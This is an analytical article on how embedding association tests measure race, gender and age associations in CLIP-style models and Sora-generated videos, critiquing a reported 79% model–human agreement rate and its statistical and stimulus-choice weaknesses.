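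They also replaced the pleasant and unpleasant attributes with new words and pictures. The words are the 25 most pleasant (such as "hugs" and "joyful") and the 25 most unpleasant (such as "cholera" and "nightmare") in a list that people had rated. The program inserts each word into six plain sentences, such as "This is the word hugs". The pictures come from OASIS, a set of 900 photos that 822 people had rated. The pleasant ones are mostly lakes, dogs, babies and rainbows, and the unpleasant ones include fires, wars, injuries and rubbish dumps.

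Race and gender have more tests than the other categories because they have extra lists of names and group terms. Ghate and colleagues chose the human figures in the table from the literature. The model figures are the mean and standard deviation over all models and all tests in the category.

| Category | Tests per model | Human effect size | Model effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 4 | 1.35 | 1.341 ± 0.446 |
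| Instruments and weapons | 4 | 1.66 | 1.490 ± 0.390 |
| Race | 8 | 1.17 | 0.248 ± 0.552 |
| Gender | 6 | 0.02 to 0.44 | 0.361 ± 0.463 |
| Age | 4 | 1.42 | 0.007 ± 0.743 |

Ghate and colleagues warn that the human and model magnitudes can't be compared directly, because the two tests differ in robustness and in how much they depend on context. The near match for flowers (1.35 and 1.341) is therefore a coincidence, and the gap for race (1.17 and 0.248) doesn't show that the models are a fifth as biased as people.

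The human figures also vary with the sample and the calculation. The 1.17 for race comes from 26 people in a laboratory in 1998, whereas Steed and Caliskan give 0.86 for the online version. For age they give 1.23 rather than 1.42. Ghate and colleagues credit the 1.42 to the original IAT paper, but Caliskan and colleagues trace it to a later online study with about 43,000 participants. The 1.35 for flowers is based on the logarithms of response times, while the same experiment gives 1.19 in plain milliseconds. The direction of each association is the same in all these figures, so a comparison with models can use it. The evidence on direction is weakest for gender, where the human range starts almost at zero.

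### Strong and weak associations

The averages for the two non-social categories are three to four standard deviations above zero, so a negative result there would be very unusual. The average is about 0.8 standard deviations above zero for gender, about 0.4 for race and practically zero for age. Slightly more than half of the variance in the 3,406 results comes from the gaps between the five category averages. The rest comes from differences between models, modality combinations and lists of targets within each category. Knowing a test's category would therefore help more in predicting its effect size in this study than knowing which model it was run on.

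The models differ most from people on age. Its effect is the second largest in the human column, ahead of flowers, but the smallest in the model column. The order of the categories is only a rough guide, because each human effect depends on its own group of participants, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to the units of measurement.

Ghate and colleagues suggest that social categories vary more because social concepts are complex and different training datasets portray them differently. Their regression, covered in a later section, links part of the variation to the choice of dataset. The tests probably contribute too. Almost anything a model encodes about a rose and a wasp helps to tell them apart, but two portraits are alike in most ways, so a smile or a dark jacket may change a face's score as much as the person's race does. These features increase the spread of scores within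 each group, which lowers d.

The result for weapons may also be strong because weapons share a subject with the unpleasant words and pictures, which has little to do with valence. The words include "murderer" and "homicide", and several of the pictures are of war. A high score for instruments over weapons is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings encode pleasantness in general. Flowers are a better check, although the pleasant pictures do include many outdoor scenes. The same problem affects the IAT, where people see similar words, such as "kill" and "murder".

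The gender results vary only slightly more than the flower results (standard deviations of 0.463 and 0.446), so the flower results stay positive mainly because their average is higher. Also, d cannot exceed 2, which leaves little room above the averages of about 1.4 for flowers and instruments and compresses their spread. Only age, and to a lesser extent race, varies much more in absolute terms.

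### Averages that run against the human direction

Because the two encoders can differ, Ghate and colleagues also averaged the results separately for each category and modality combination. Of the 20 averages, 17 are positive. All eight averages for flowers and instruments are above 1, so these associations hold whether the test uses pictures, text or both. The gender averages are also positive in all four combinations, but smaller.

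The table below gives the direction of the averages for race and age, where a plus sign stands for the direction found in people.

| Targets | Attributes | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Images | + | − |
| Images | Text | − | − |
| Text | Text | + | + |
| Text | Images | + | + |

The models associate old people more with pleasant things when photos represent the two age groups, but young people more when first names do. The overall average is only 0.007 because these positive and negative results almost cancel, not because the models are neutral about age. Ghate and colleagues suspect that photos and names give different results because old-fashioned names are too rare in the training data and photos convey more about a person, which a later section examines.

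Race follows a different pattern. Both tests with image targets use the same faces, but European Americans are closer to the pleasant pictures and African Americans are closer to the pleasant words. The faces alone can't explain this reversal, so the attributes must matter too. The pleasant pictures might share visual features that words lack, such as lighting, with one set of portraits. The models' two encoders might also have different associations with race, as *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found for a single model.

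Comparing text with images corresponds most closely to image search and zero-shot classification. For race, the average runs against the human direction only when photos of people are compared with descriptive words. The claim that CLIP-style models "reproduce human racial bias" is therefore true of most of the averages but not of this one.

Ghate and colleagues tested 131 models, but they drew on Steed and Caliskan's race and age tests, which had only six photos per group. If the older people in those photos happened to be smiling more, all 131 models would receive the same misleading input, and averaging over the models would not correct for it. The study therefore gives good evidence of how these models respond to these particular faces, but much weaker evidence of how they would respond to others, as the change in iGPT's race result illustrates.

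Overall, about 79% of the individual results have the expected sign, but the results are nearly uniform for flowers and instruments and mixed for people.

### Videos generated by Sora

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to videos that OpenAI's Sora generated from written descriptions. VEAT stands for Video Embedding Association Test. The team made 3,660 five-second clips in 122 sets of 30, typing every prompt by hand because Sora had no public programming interface. Most prompts were as simple as "A video of a rose". Prompts for people specified a face on a grey background, so that the setting would not affect the result. The pleasant clips came from ten words such as "love" and "peace", and the unpleasant ones from ten words such as "murder" and "filth".

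For each clip, the program took a frame every quarter of a second, computed an embedding for each of the 20 frames with CLIP's image encoder, and averaged the embeddings. It then calculated d in the usual way. A positive d in the table means that the first group is closer to the pleasant clips.

| First group | Second group | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Insects | 1.54 |
| Instruments | Weapons | 1.18 |
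| European American names | African American names | 1.04 |
| Female terms | Male terms | 0.98 |
| European Americans | African Americans | 1.13 |
| Women | Men | 1.07 |
| European American men | African American men | 1.41 |
| European American women | European American men | 1.15 |
| African American women | European American men | 1.35 |
| African American women | European American women | 0.24 |

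All four tests adapted from the word-vector study came out in the expected direction. The social associations are strong here but were weak on average in the 131 models, perhaps because the plain prompts removed much of the variation found in real portraits. The difference between European and African Americans is large for men but small and not significant for women, so a single figure for race doesn't show how much the result depends on gender. Sun and colleagues didn't test age, the category with the most mixed results in the 131 models.

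Sun and colleagues checked the method against human judgement using ten themes from OASIS, five that people had rated very pleasant and five very unpleasant. They generated 30 clips of each theme with Sora and scored the themes with the single-category version of the test. The scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ratings. All five pleasant themes had positive scores, from 0.09 for penguins to 0.50 for rainbows, and all five unpleasant themes had negative ones, from −0.23 for tumours to −0.93 for war.

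That correlation mostly reflects the gap between the pleasant and unpleasant themes, because Sun and colleagues included nothing in between. Among the five unpleasant themes alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.04. The check therefore shows that the method can distinguish pleasant themes from unpleasant ones, such as a beach from a rubbish dump, but not that it can rank things by how pleasant people find them. People had also rated the OASIS photos rather than Sora's clips, and the themes included no social groups.

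Another difficulty is that the test itself uses CLIP. If CLIP's image encoder already places European American faces nearer to pleasant pictures, as the all-image average for the 131 models suggests, the test could give a positive result even for videos that portrayed both groups in the same way. The d of 1.13 for race therefore measures the combined effect of Sora and CLIP. Human ratings of how pleasant the videos are would help separate the two, but Sun and colleagues asked their annotators about the apparent race and gender of the people shown, not about pleasantness.

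The study also used those annotations to compare videos of 17 occupations and seven awards with employment and award records. An occupation's association with men correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of its workers who are men, and its association with European Americans correlated at 0.83 with the percentage who are White. For the awards, the correlations were 0.88 for gender and 0.99 for race. The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because four of the seven awards have never gone to a Black laureate. These correlations measure agreement with the records, not with people's attitudes.

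The annotators judged that more than 27 of the 30 clips of doctors showed men, yet the embeddings showed practically no gender association for doctors (effect size d = −0.04). Sun and colleagues attribute this mismatch to clothing and other visual cues of the occupation, which the faces labelled simply "man" and "woman" lacked. When they compared the clips with explicitly male and female doctors instead, d rose above 0.8.

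## How is the agreement rate counted, and what is it made of?

The 79% agreement rate is the share of results in which d is above zero, the direction that Ghate and colleagues expected from people. This is 2,686 of 3,406 results, or 78.86%. Flowers and instruments account for about two fifths of those 2,686. Without them, the agreement rate is about 69%, ranging from roughly 50% for age to 78% for gender.

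### Three rates from the same results

The rule ignores the size of d. A d of 0.01 counts as full agreement and a d of −0.01 as full disagreement, even though a slightly different photo could change one into the other.

Ghate and colleagues also report 20 averages, one for each combination of category and modality, and 17 of them are positive, a second rate of 85%. (The paper calls these averages "EATs", but there were 26 tests per model, not 20.) An average can be positive even when many models have negative results. If 71 models had a d of 0.3 and the other 60 had −0.1, the average would be 0.12, and the 60 negative results would not affect the rate. Flowers and instruments also count for more in this rate than in one based on individual tests, because they make up eight of the 20 averages (40%) but only eight of the 26 tests (31%).

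The third rate, 70.23%, is the share of results with a d of at least 0.2. That is 2,392 results, so 294 of the 2,686 that agree have a d between 0 and 0.2. The paper calls a d of 0.2 or more "significant", but 0.2 is only the conventional threshold for a small effect. The 70.23% doesn't show how many results would pass a permutation test, because that also depends on the number of items. With six photos per group, as in the race and age tests, d must reach about 0.95 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. With 150 sentences on each side, a d of 0.2 would be enough, even if the sentences came from only 25 names.

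A result that fails such a test shouldn't count as disagreement either. Schröder and colleagues point out that the test can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but can't rule one out. A d of 0.1 on a race test with six photos per group is compatible with a moderate association in either direction.

### Flowers and instruments raise the rate

Ghate and colleagues don't break the 78.86% down by category, so the breakdown below is a new calculation from their published totals, averages and standard deviations. An exact count is possible with the code and data they released.

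The calculation depends on the number of tests in each category, but the paper describes the text tests in two ways. In the main text, names and group terms represent the human groups in separate tests, which suggests two tests each for race, gender and age. The appendix lists three for race (two lists of names and one of terms), two for gender and one for age. Both add up to six, so the split between social and non-social tests is the same.

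The paper's regression output supports the appendix. The regression groups results by category and modality combination, and the largest group has 393 results, which is three tests on each of 131 models. With two tests per category, no group could have more than 262. The average group size of 170.3 also implies 20 groups, although the main text mentions 16.

Across 131 models, the eight non-social tests give 1,048 results and the 18 social tests give 2,358. If every non-social result agrees, the remaining 1,638 agreements come from the social tests, a rate of 69.5%. This is the lowest possible rate, because each non-social disagreement would mean one more agreement among the social results. Even if 5% of the non-social results disagreed, the social rate would rise only to about 72%.

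On average, a model agrees with people on 12.5 of the 18 social tests, compared with nine expected by chance. The same subtraction for the stricter threshold shows that 1,344 social results, or 57%, have a d of at least 0.2.

The published averages and standard deviations give a rough check. If the results in each category follow a normal curve, the share above zero depends only on the average divided by the standard deviation. For race, that is 0.248 / 0.552, or 0.45, which puts 67% of the results above zero. The table gives the estimates for all five categories.

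| Category | Results | d above 0 | d at least 0.2 | d at most −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 524 | over 99% | 99% | under 1% |
| Instruments and weapons | 524 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% |
| Race | 1,048 | 67% | 53% | 21% |
| Gender | 786 | 78% | 64% | 11% |
| Age | 524 | 50% | 40% | 39% |

The estimates give an overall rate of 77.3%, compared with the actual 78.86%, and a social rate of 67%, compared with at least 69.5%. They are slightly low but close enough to show where the disagreements are. They are least reliable for age, because photos and names tend to give opposite results and the age results probably form two clusters rather than one bell shape. Still, about four in ten age results probably go in the opposite direction from people's associations, with a d of at least 0.2 in size.

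The overall rate also depends on which tests the researchers chose. Leaving out instruments and weapons would lower it to about 75%. Doubling the number of non-social tests would raise it to about 84%, with no change in any model. So another study could report 84% without its models being more like people.

### Why 3,406 results are not 3,406 observations

The 3,406 results depend on each other in two ways, so the 95% margin of error around 78.86% is probably larger than the 1.4 percentage points it would be if they were independent.

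The 131 models were trained on only 26 datasets, which Ghate and colleagues group into ten families for their regression. All nine OpenAI models learned from the same 400 million image-text pairs. LAION-400M and LAION-80M are subsets of LAION-2B, and the DataComp and DFN datasets were both selected from CommonPool, a pool of web images. The team removed duplicates but counted models that differ only in size as separate observations, even though they may have learned much the same associations.

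The tests also share stimuli. For example, the same photos of young and old people appear in two tests, once with pleasant and unpleasant pictures and once with words. An oddity in one photo can therefore affect 262 results in the same direction.

If all the models gave the same sign on each test, the 3,406 results would contain no more information than 26, and the margin of error would be about 16 points instead of 1.4. The real margin lies between the two. The regression gives a rough idea of how much information is lost, at least for the size of d. After accounting for the models' dataset, architecture and size, the variance is 0.463 between the regression's 20 groups and 0.195 within them. Because so much of the variation is between groups, the 3,406 results are equivalent to fewer than 30 independent ones for predicting the average d on a new kind of test. Part of that variation comes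 from the difference between tests about flowers and tests about people, so the loss would be smaller for social tests alone.

A sign test shows how much the choice of unit matters. It gives the probability of getting at least as many positive results as the study found if each result were a fair coin toss.

| Unit | Number that agree | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All individual results | 2,686 of 3,406 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
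| Social results, if all non-social ones agree | 1,638 of 2,358 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Averages by category and modality combination | 17 of 20 | 0.001 |
| Social averages only | 9 of 12 | 0.07 |
| Sets of social targets | 4 of 5 | 0.19 |

The 12 social averages still overlap, because each set of faces or names contributes two of them, one with word attributes and one with picture attributes. The last row therefore counts each kind of target once. There are six kinds, photos and text for each of race, gender and age. Both averages are positive for four of them and negative for photos of young and old people. Photos of European and African Americans have one positive and one negative average, so the sign test leaves them out.

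Using the thousands of results as the unit tests whether these models tend to agree with people on these particular photos and words, and they clearly do. To test whether the agreement would extend to other social categories and other ways of depicting them, the unit has to be the target. Five or 12 signs are too few to show that it would, but a p-value of 0.07 or 0.19 is not evidence that it wouldn't. The gender averages also count as agreement only because the team expected women to be the more pleasant group, a choice that the next section examines.

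### What would chance look like?

The natural baseline for the agreement rate is 50%, because swapping the two target sets reverses the sign of d. Random splits of one pool of photos into two target sets would give positive and negative values of d equally often in the long run.

However, when all the models are tested on the same photos, an accidental feature of those photos can give most of them the same sign. For example, if the photos of one group and the pleasant pictures both happen to be brighter, nearly all 131 models might give a positive d with no social association involved. If a shared accident like this determined the result of each of the 18 social tests, the agreement rate would still average 50% over many such studies, but with a standard deviation of about 12 points. A rate of 69.5% would then be only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. This is an extreme case, but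 a comparison with 50% needs controls for such accidents, and Ghate and colleagues report none.

One control is to run the same tests on untrained networks, whose weights are random numbers. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases*, did this for image models, though not for CLIP. They ran 39 image tests, using photos from the earlier study of iGPT and SimCLRv2, on 15 ResNet-50 networks, of which 11 were trained without labels, one was trained with labels and three were untrained. The untrained networks showed 13 associations, whereas chance would produce about four even at 0.1, the loosest significance level the team considered.

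Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that simple properties of the pictures were responsible, so they shuffled the pixels within each target picture, which destroys shape and texture but keeps the colours. Eleven of the 13 associations survived, and some became more significant. In the untrained networks, for example, the comparison of light and dark skin gave a d of 1.40 with the original photos and 1.01 with shuffled ones. The team notes that the pleasant pictures and the photos of light skin contain brighter pixels, while the unpleasant pictures contain darker ones.

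In the untrained networks, insects were closer than flowers to the pleasant pictures (d = −0.54), while in the network trained with labels, flowers were closer (d = 1.73). The flower association in that network must therefore come from training. The untrained networks gave 0.44 for race and −0.29 for age, neither significant. So the control supports the flower result, casts doubt on the skin-tone result and leaves the race and age results open.

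These findings don't transfer directly to the 131 models, because most of those use a different kind of image encoder, the transformer, and the pleasant and unpleasant pictures are new. The control is also less useful for tests that compare images with text. The two encoders in an untrained CLIP-style model are unrelated, so the sign of such a test would vary from one set of random weights to the next. For all-image and all-text tests, though, the control would take little compute, since it requires no training. A program could create several untrained versions of each of the 55 architectures and run those tests on them. If the untrained models agreed with people on race about as often as the trained ones do, agreement on those tests would be weak evidence about what the trained models had learned.

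A second control is to train a model on the same images and captions but shuffle which caption goes with which image. The nearest equivalent is an experiment on word vectors. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) describes training them on five copies of Wikipedia with the words in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no word could have a real association with men or women. Yet common words still appeared more male, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words appeared female. A measure computed directly from how often words occur together showed no clear dependence on frequency.

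This matters for names because some of the groups in the text tests have rarer names than others. If frequency alone can shift a name towards the pleasant or unpleasant words, a test may count that shift as agreement or disagreement. The experiment was about gender rather than valence, and CLIP-style models learn differently, so the effect may be absent in them. Ghate and colleagues suggest examining the frequency of their stimuli in future work.

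Shuffling all the captions would take a lot of compute for a model of normal size, because the model would have to be trained from scratch. It would also destroy nearly everything the model could learn about how images relate to text. Shuffling captions only among pictures of people might be more informative. The flower association should then survive, while any social association that came from the pairing of faces with words should disappear. No study appears to have tried either version with CLIP-style models, or to have used untrained ones as a baseline.

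The remaining control uses random target sets. A permutation test does this for one model and one test, and *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, for example, applies it to CLIP. But it doesn't show how often many models make the same error. To measure that, one could mix the names or faces from both groups, split them at random, and run the same split on all 131 models. Average agreement over many splits would be 50% by symmetry, so the useful measure is how often 100 or more models give the same sign on a single split. If that happened often, agreement among models would be weak evidence of a shared social association.

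### Better ways to report agreement

A single agreement rate combines tests that measure different things. For gender and science, *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found a large, significant negative effect in CLIP's text embeddings and a much smaller, non-significant positive effect in its image embeddings. Counting only the signs would give one agreement and one disagreement, or a rate of 50%. Reporting the two results separately, with their effect sizes and p-values, would show a clear association in the text embeddings and no clear evidence of one in the image embeddings.

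For the 131 models, this means reporting one line for each of the 20 combinations of category and modality, with the average d, the share of models above zero and the number of photos or words. The share alone isn't enough, because it would be 100% whether every model had a d of 0.05 or 1.5. Reporting the two target sets separately would also help, because d gives only the difference between them.

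Each line also needs an interval that reflects both kinds of dependence. One way to get it is to resample the data 1,000 times. Each round draws dataset families at random, with replacement, and includes every model in each family drawn. It also resamples the faces or names and the pleasant and unpleasant items, then recalculates the average d. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When a test puts one name into several sentences, each round must draw names rather than sentences, so that near-copies don't count as new evidence.

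Such intervals would probably be wide for the tests with only six photos per group, no matter how many models the study included. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that measured bias in CLIP models depends on which subset of an image collection researchers use, and argues that a single value for the whole collection can hide differences between subsets.

An interval can also show that the difference in similarity behind a large d may be close to zero. In one example by Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, the effect size looked large, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.005 to 0.061.

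Researchers can also report scores for single items. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) does this for short statements about jobs and activities. Each statement's score is its average cosine similarity to a set of male faces minus its average similarity to a set of female faces. Readers can then see which statements lean furthest and which are close to zero, not just which way the whole set leans.

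Graded scores allow a stricter comparison than agreement in sign, which requires only that people and models fall on the same side of zero. The average effects for race, gender and age all agree in sign, but their order is reversed. From largest to smallest, they run age, race, gender in people and gender, race, age in the models. Across all five categories, the correlation between the human and model effects is about 0.43, if the human figure for gender is the midpoint of its range. With only five points, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The human figures also come from different groups of participants, so the reversed order is only suggestive.

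A better comparison would use human data on the same photos and names the models receive. If 100 people rated how pleasant each of 80 faces looked, or took an Implicit Association Test with those faces, researchers could correlate the human scores with the model's scores face by face. They should calculate the correlation within each category, because a correlation across flowers, weapons and people would mostly reflect the gap between flowers and weapons.

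## How much do the expected direction and the stimuli decide?

The agreement rate depends on choices researchers make before running any model: which direction of association counts as human-like, and which words and pictures represent each category. For gender, the expected direction is based mainly on studies of other models, and reversing it would cut the overall rate from about 79% to 66%. For race and age, the sign of a result can depend on details of the photos, such as who is smiling.

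### The expected direction for gender

Ghate and colleagues expected models to associate women with pleasantness more than men. They cite Caliskan and colleagues (2022) and Charlesworth and colleagues (2024) in support, but both papers studied embeddings rather than people. A positive gender result therefore shows that a CLIP-style model agrees with earlier models, and only indirectly that it agrees with people.

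The human evidence they list is limited to a range of IAT effect sizes, from 0.02 to 0.44, from a 2013 book chapter by Baron and colleagues on gender and the self-concept. The lower end means practically no preference, and the table that gives the range doesn't show which gender the participants preferred. Such a range could arise if women preferred women and men had little preference, because the average would then depend on the mix of participants.

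Six of the 26 tests are about gender, and they account for 786 results. By the estimate in the previous section, about 615 of these are above zero. If men were the expected group, those 615 would count as disagreement and the other 171 as agreement. Agreement would drop by 444 results, which would lower the overall rate by about 13 points, to 66%. The rate for the social tests alone would fall from 69.5% to about 51%, close to chance. Without the gender tests, the overall rate would stay at 79%, and the rate for the race and age tests together would be about 65%. These figures are new estimates from the published averages, not counts.

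The appendix also makes it unclear what a positive d means in the gender test. Its list of tests puts the expected group first for flowers, instruments, race and age, but puts "Male" first for gender. If the program used that order, a positive d means that the model associates men more strongly with pleasantness, and the agreement rate under the paper's own rule is actually about 66%. If the program used the order in the main text, the only problem is the inconsistent list. Anyone can settle this by checking which set the public code treats as the first.

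In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each group separately. They measured valence for six groups in two CLIP models and BLIP-2, using words and pictures from the same two rated collections. The table gives the standardised scores, where a higher score means a more pleasant association. The score for Asian men is calculated from the other five, since standardised scores average zero.

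| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| White | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Black | −1.43 | −1.31 |

Women score higher than men among Asian people, the same among White people and slightly lower among Black people. Averaged over the three groups, women score about 0.15 higher than men, whereas the scores of White and Black people differ by about 1.8. These results give little support to "women are more pleasant" as a general rule for such models.

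The choice of expected direction also changes the interpretation of other results. Among the 131 models, those that did better on a set of 35 image tasks tended to have lower gender scores in two of the four modality combinations (r = −0.51 and −0.27). Ghate and colleagues interpret this as a move away from the expected stereotype, towards men. If men were the expected group, the same correlations would show that better models tend to be closer to the expected stereotype.

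### Whose associations count as human?

The human direction is better established for race and age, but it was still measured in particular groups of people. The effect size for race comes from 26 participants at one American university, and the contrast between European and African Americans is also American. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that its faces and rated pictures come from collections made in the United States and may not reflect how people elsewhere respond to them.

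Some of the training data are far more international. WebLI, one of the 26 datasets, has text in more than 100 languages, and fewer than half of the five billion captions in LAION-5B are identifiably English. A model trained on such data might match the associations of people whom no American IAT has sampled, and that match would be counted as a disagreement. Two sets of participants can produce opposite signs on the same test, as the Korean and Japanese American students did when each group favoured its own.

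Results from many countries on the same IAT would show which directions are widely shared. Where countries differ, researchers need to name the population when they report an agreement rate, as in "agrees with American participants on about two thirds of race tests", because no one can check a claim that a model "agrees with humans".

### How a stimulus can shift the result

Stimuli matter because cosine similarity reflects everything in an embedding, not only the property that a researcher wants to measure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, make this argument about text embeddings. They suppose, generously, that each embedding e splits neatly into a part c for the intended concept and a part z for nuisance features, such as topic and style. The cosine of two embeddings is then

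cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (length of e₁ × length of e₂)

If the z parts are much larger than the c parts, the z parts largely determine the cosine. For example, if c is 0.3 for one text and −0.3 for another, and z is 0.95 for both, their cosine is 0.82 even though the texts are opposites on the concept.

Li and colleagues also prove that a model can't learn to separate c from z without further assumptions, because rotating the hidden factors would leave the data equally likely. The proof covers models that only fit the distribution of their data. It doesn't apply directly to CLIP-style training, which has a different objective, but the formula for the cosine does.

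An EAT avoids part of the problem because it compares differences. For embeddings of length 1, the same split turns the numerator of d into

(c_X − c_Y) · (c_A − c_B) + (z_X − z_Y) · (z_A − z_B)

where c_X is the average of c over the first target set, and so on. Li and colleagues don't take this step, but it follows from their formula. A nuisance feature that both target sets share cancels out, and so does one that both attribute sets share. A feature shifts d only if it differs between the targets and also between the attributes. Brightness did both in the skin-tone test on untrained networks.

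### Problem items in the published lists

Several of the pleasant and unpleasant items Ghate and colleagues used could have this double connection. The researchers didn't test the items one by one, so the table's effects are inferences from their published lists. A rise in d means a shift towards the direction they expected from people.

| Items | Possible link to a target group | Possible effect |
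|---|---|---|
| Two unpleasant pictures of Ku Klux Klan rallies | Texts about racism mention both the Klan and African Americans | African American names move closer to unpleasant pictures, and d rises |
| The same two pictures | The people at the rallies are White and often wear white robes | Photos of European Americans move closer to unpleasant pictures, and d falls |
| "murderer", "homicide", "terrorist" | Captions about violence more often accompany pictures of men | Men move closer to unpleasant words, and d rises |
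| "brotherhood" | The word contains "brother" | Male terms move closer to pleasant words, and d falls |
| "cholera", "genocide" | News pictures of epidemics and wars often come from Africa | Photos of African Americans move closer to unpleasant words, and d rises |
| Two pleasant pictures of babies | Babies are young | Photos of young people move closer to pleasant pictures, and d rises |

A model could show any of these effects without encoding a general attitude to the group. Texts about racism mention its victims as well as its perpetrators, so the model could place an African American name near a picture of a Klan rally simply because both relate to racism.

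The link between "terrorist" and men has some direct support. When Hamidieh and colleagues searched for that word in CLIP, the results were mostly Middle Eastern men. They looked for the source of such results and found the same stereotypes in a large dataset used to train CLIP models. This association with terrorism is harmful in its own right, but a test of valence mixes it with everything else that makes a word unpleasant.

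Two of the 25 unpleasant pictures can noticeably change d. Suppose one group's names have a cosine with the two Klan pictures that is 0.05 higher than the other group's. This raises their average cosine with the unpleasant pictures by 2/25 × 0.05, or 0.004. If the names' scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, d changes by about 0.2, which is the threshold Ghate and colleagues use for a significant effect. Researchers could measure each item's actual influence by leaving it out and recalculating d, which would take almost no compute because the embeddings already exist.

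In the all-image tests, old people came out as more pleasant. The pictures of babies can't explain this, since they would push the result in the other direction.

### Choosing stimuli because they agree with people

Ghate and colleagues compared their new attributes with those in the original sentence and image tests. With the new attributes, the variance of the effect sizes fell from 0.62 to 0.59 (4.8%), and in the all-text tests it fell by 33.96%. The share of results with an effect size (d) of at least 0.2 rose from 67.88% to 70.23%, or by about 80 results. They describe this as better alignment with human stereotypes and count it in favour of the new attributes.

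That last argument is circular if the purpose is to find out how far models agree with people. Someone who tried 20 word lists and kept the one with the most agreement would get a high rate, partly because of that selection, even if the models' associations were only loosely related to people's.

The circularity probably had little effect in this case. Ghate and colleagues had an independent reason for choosing the items, their human valence ratings, and the gain was only 2.35 points. The direction of the averages was also largely the same with the old attributes.

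Lower variance is a better argument, but not a decisive one, because some of the variance between models is noise from odd words or pictures and some is real difference in what the models learned. A list that gave every model the same score would have no variance and would be useless for comparing them. The improvement was also uneven. Eight of the 26 tests use only text, so a fall of a third in their variance would lower the average by about a tenth if all the combinations had started with equal variance. The average fell by about half that, so the new pictures may have reduced variance only a little or even increased it.

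A sounder procedure would be to choose attributes using only flowers and instruments, fix the list, and then run the social tests once. Success with flowers would show that the list captures valence, and the researchers would have no chance to pick attributes that favour a particular result for race or age.

### Names and the age reversal

The 131 models favoured old people when tested with photos and young people when tested with first names. Ghate and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of old-fashioned names.

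If a name is rare in a text encoder's training data, its embedding should be unreliable. That would scatter the results, so rarity alone doesn't explain a consistent preference for young names. Such a preference could arise if, for example, rare names tended to lie closer to unpleasant words. The experiments on word vectors trained on shuffled text show that frequency can create a false gender association, so a similar effect on valence is plausible. Researchers could test this by comparing old-fashioned names with equally rare modern names. If the preference for young names disappeared, frequency would be the likely cause.

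Names also indicate when someone was born rather than how old they are. The names in the age test come from an IAT from around 2000, so many people with the "young" names are now middle-aged, and recent captions containing those names may accompany pictures of them at that age. The text tests for race and gender also include words for the group itself, but for age the appendix lists only names. Phrases such as "a young person" and "an old person" would test associations with age more directly.

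The photos have the opposite problem. They show age directly, but along with much else that could affect the result.

### Synthetic faces that vary one attribute at a time

In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) measured how much such details matter in one CLIP model, ViT-B/32. They used 18,000 computer-generated faces. An image generator produced 100 starting faces, each in six versions, one for each combination of three races (Asian, Black and White) and two genders. Each version appeared in 30 images: the original, nine other ages, nine other degrees of smiling, seven other kinds of lighting and four other poses. Nine people annotated each image for each attribute to check that the changes had worked.

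The team compared the faces with adjectives that psychologists use to study first impressions, such as "friendly", "competent" and "threatening". For each adjective, it took the cosine between a face and a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person", then subtracted the cosine between the same face and "a photo of a person". This was necessary because the neutral phrase was already closer to some groups than to others, with Asian women the closest and Black men the furthest.

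The program repeatedly picked two images that differed in only one attribute and recorded how much their scores differed. The largest differences came from changing the individual while keeping race, gender and everything else the same. Smiling made more difference than age. Lighting made about as much difference as age, though the two may not be exactly equal, since the test for a difference between them gave a p-value of 0.06.

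The result for individuals means that tests with six photos per group depend heavily on which six people are chosen. More photos reduce this problem. In a version of the EAT for speech, *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (2023) found that going from two to ten stimuli could double the precision of the effect size. That is close to the improvement statistical theory predicts, which is the square root of five. By the same rule, going from six faces to 40 would make d about 2.6 times as precise. But adding photos doesn't help if one group still smiles more than the other.

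Smiling can distort an EAT score more than lighting or pose can. When Hausladen and colleagues changed the lighting, scores for positive and negative adjectives rose and fell together (r = 0.93), and pose had a similar effect (r = 0.79). An EAT subtracts unpleasant from pleasant associations, which cancels much of such a change. Smiling raised the positive scores and lowered the negative ones, so the subtraction adds the two effects. Ghate and colleagues' word list makes this worse because its pleasant words include "smiling", "laugh" and "cheerful". Broader smiles among the older people could therefore produce the age reversal.

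Smiling can also change how the groups rank. Of the six groups, Black women scored lowest for competence when smiling least and highest when smiling most. A researcher who picked serious portraits would conclude that the model associates Black women with incompetence, and one who picked smiling portraits would conclude the opposite.

The effect of age didn't have a single direction either. Warmth scores rose with age for men of all three races. For Black women they fell until middle age and then rose, while for White women they rose and then fell. Competence scores fell with age for White and Black women but stayed roughly constant for men. A single score comparing "old" with "young" averages over these differences. Hausladen and colleagues also compared the trends with a study of human ratings, in which perceived warmth fell between youth and middle age for White women and didn't change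 for White men. The model matched neither pattern, although the human study had fewer age groups and didn't control for expression or lighting.

When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two public collections of real photos (38,744 and 14,630 images), the age trends for Black women were no longer apparent. They conclude that uncontrolled differences between the photos hid the trends. The trends could also come partly from the image generator, which may have made older Black women look different in ways that the annotators didn't rate. Six summary measures of bias were broadly similar for the synthetic and real faces, but that doesn't rule out such an effect for one group at particular ages. The study also covers only one CLIP model, and the faces of different ages all have the same expression.

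### Edited versions of the same photo

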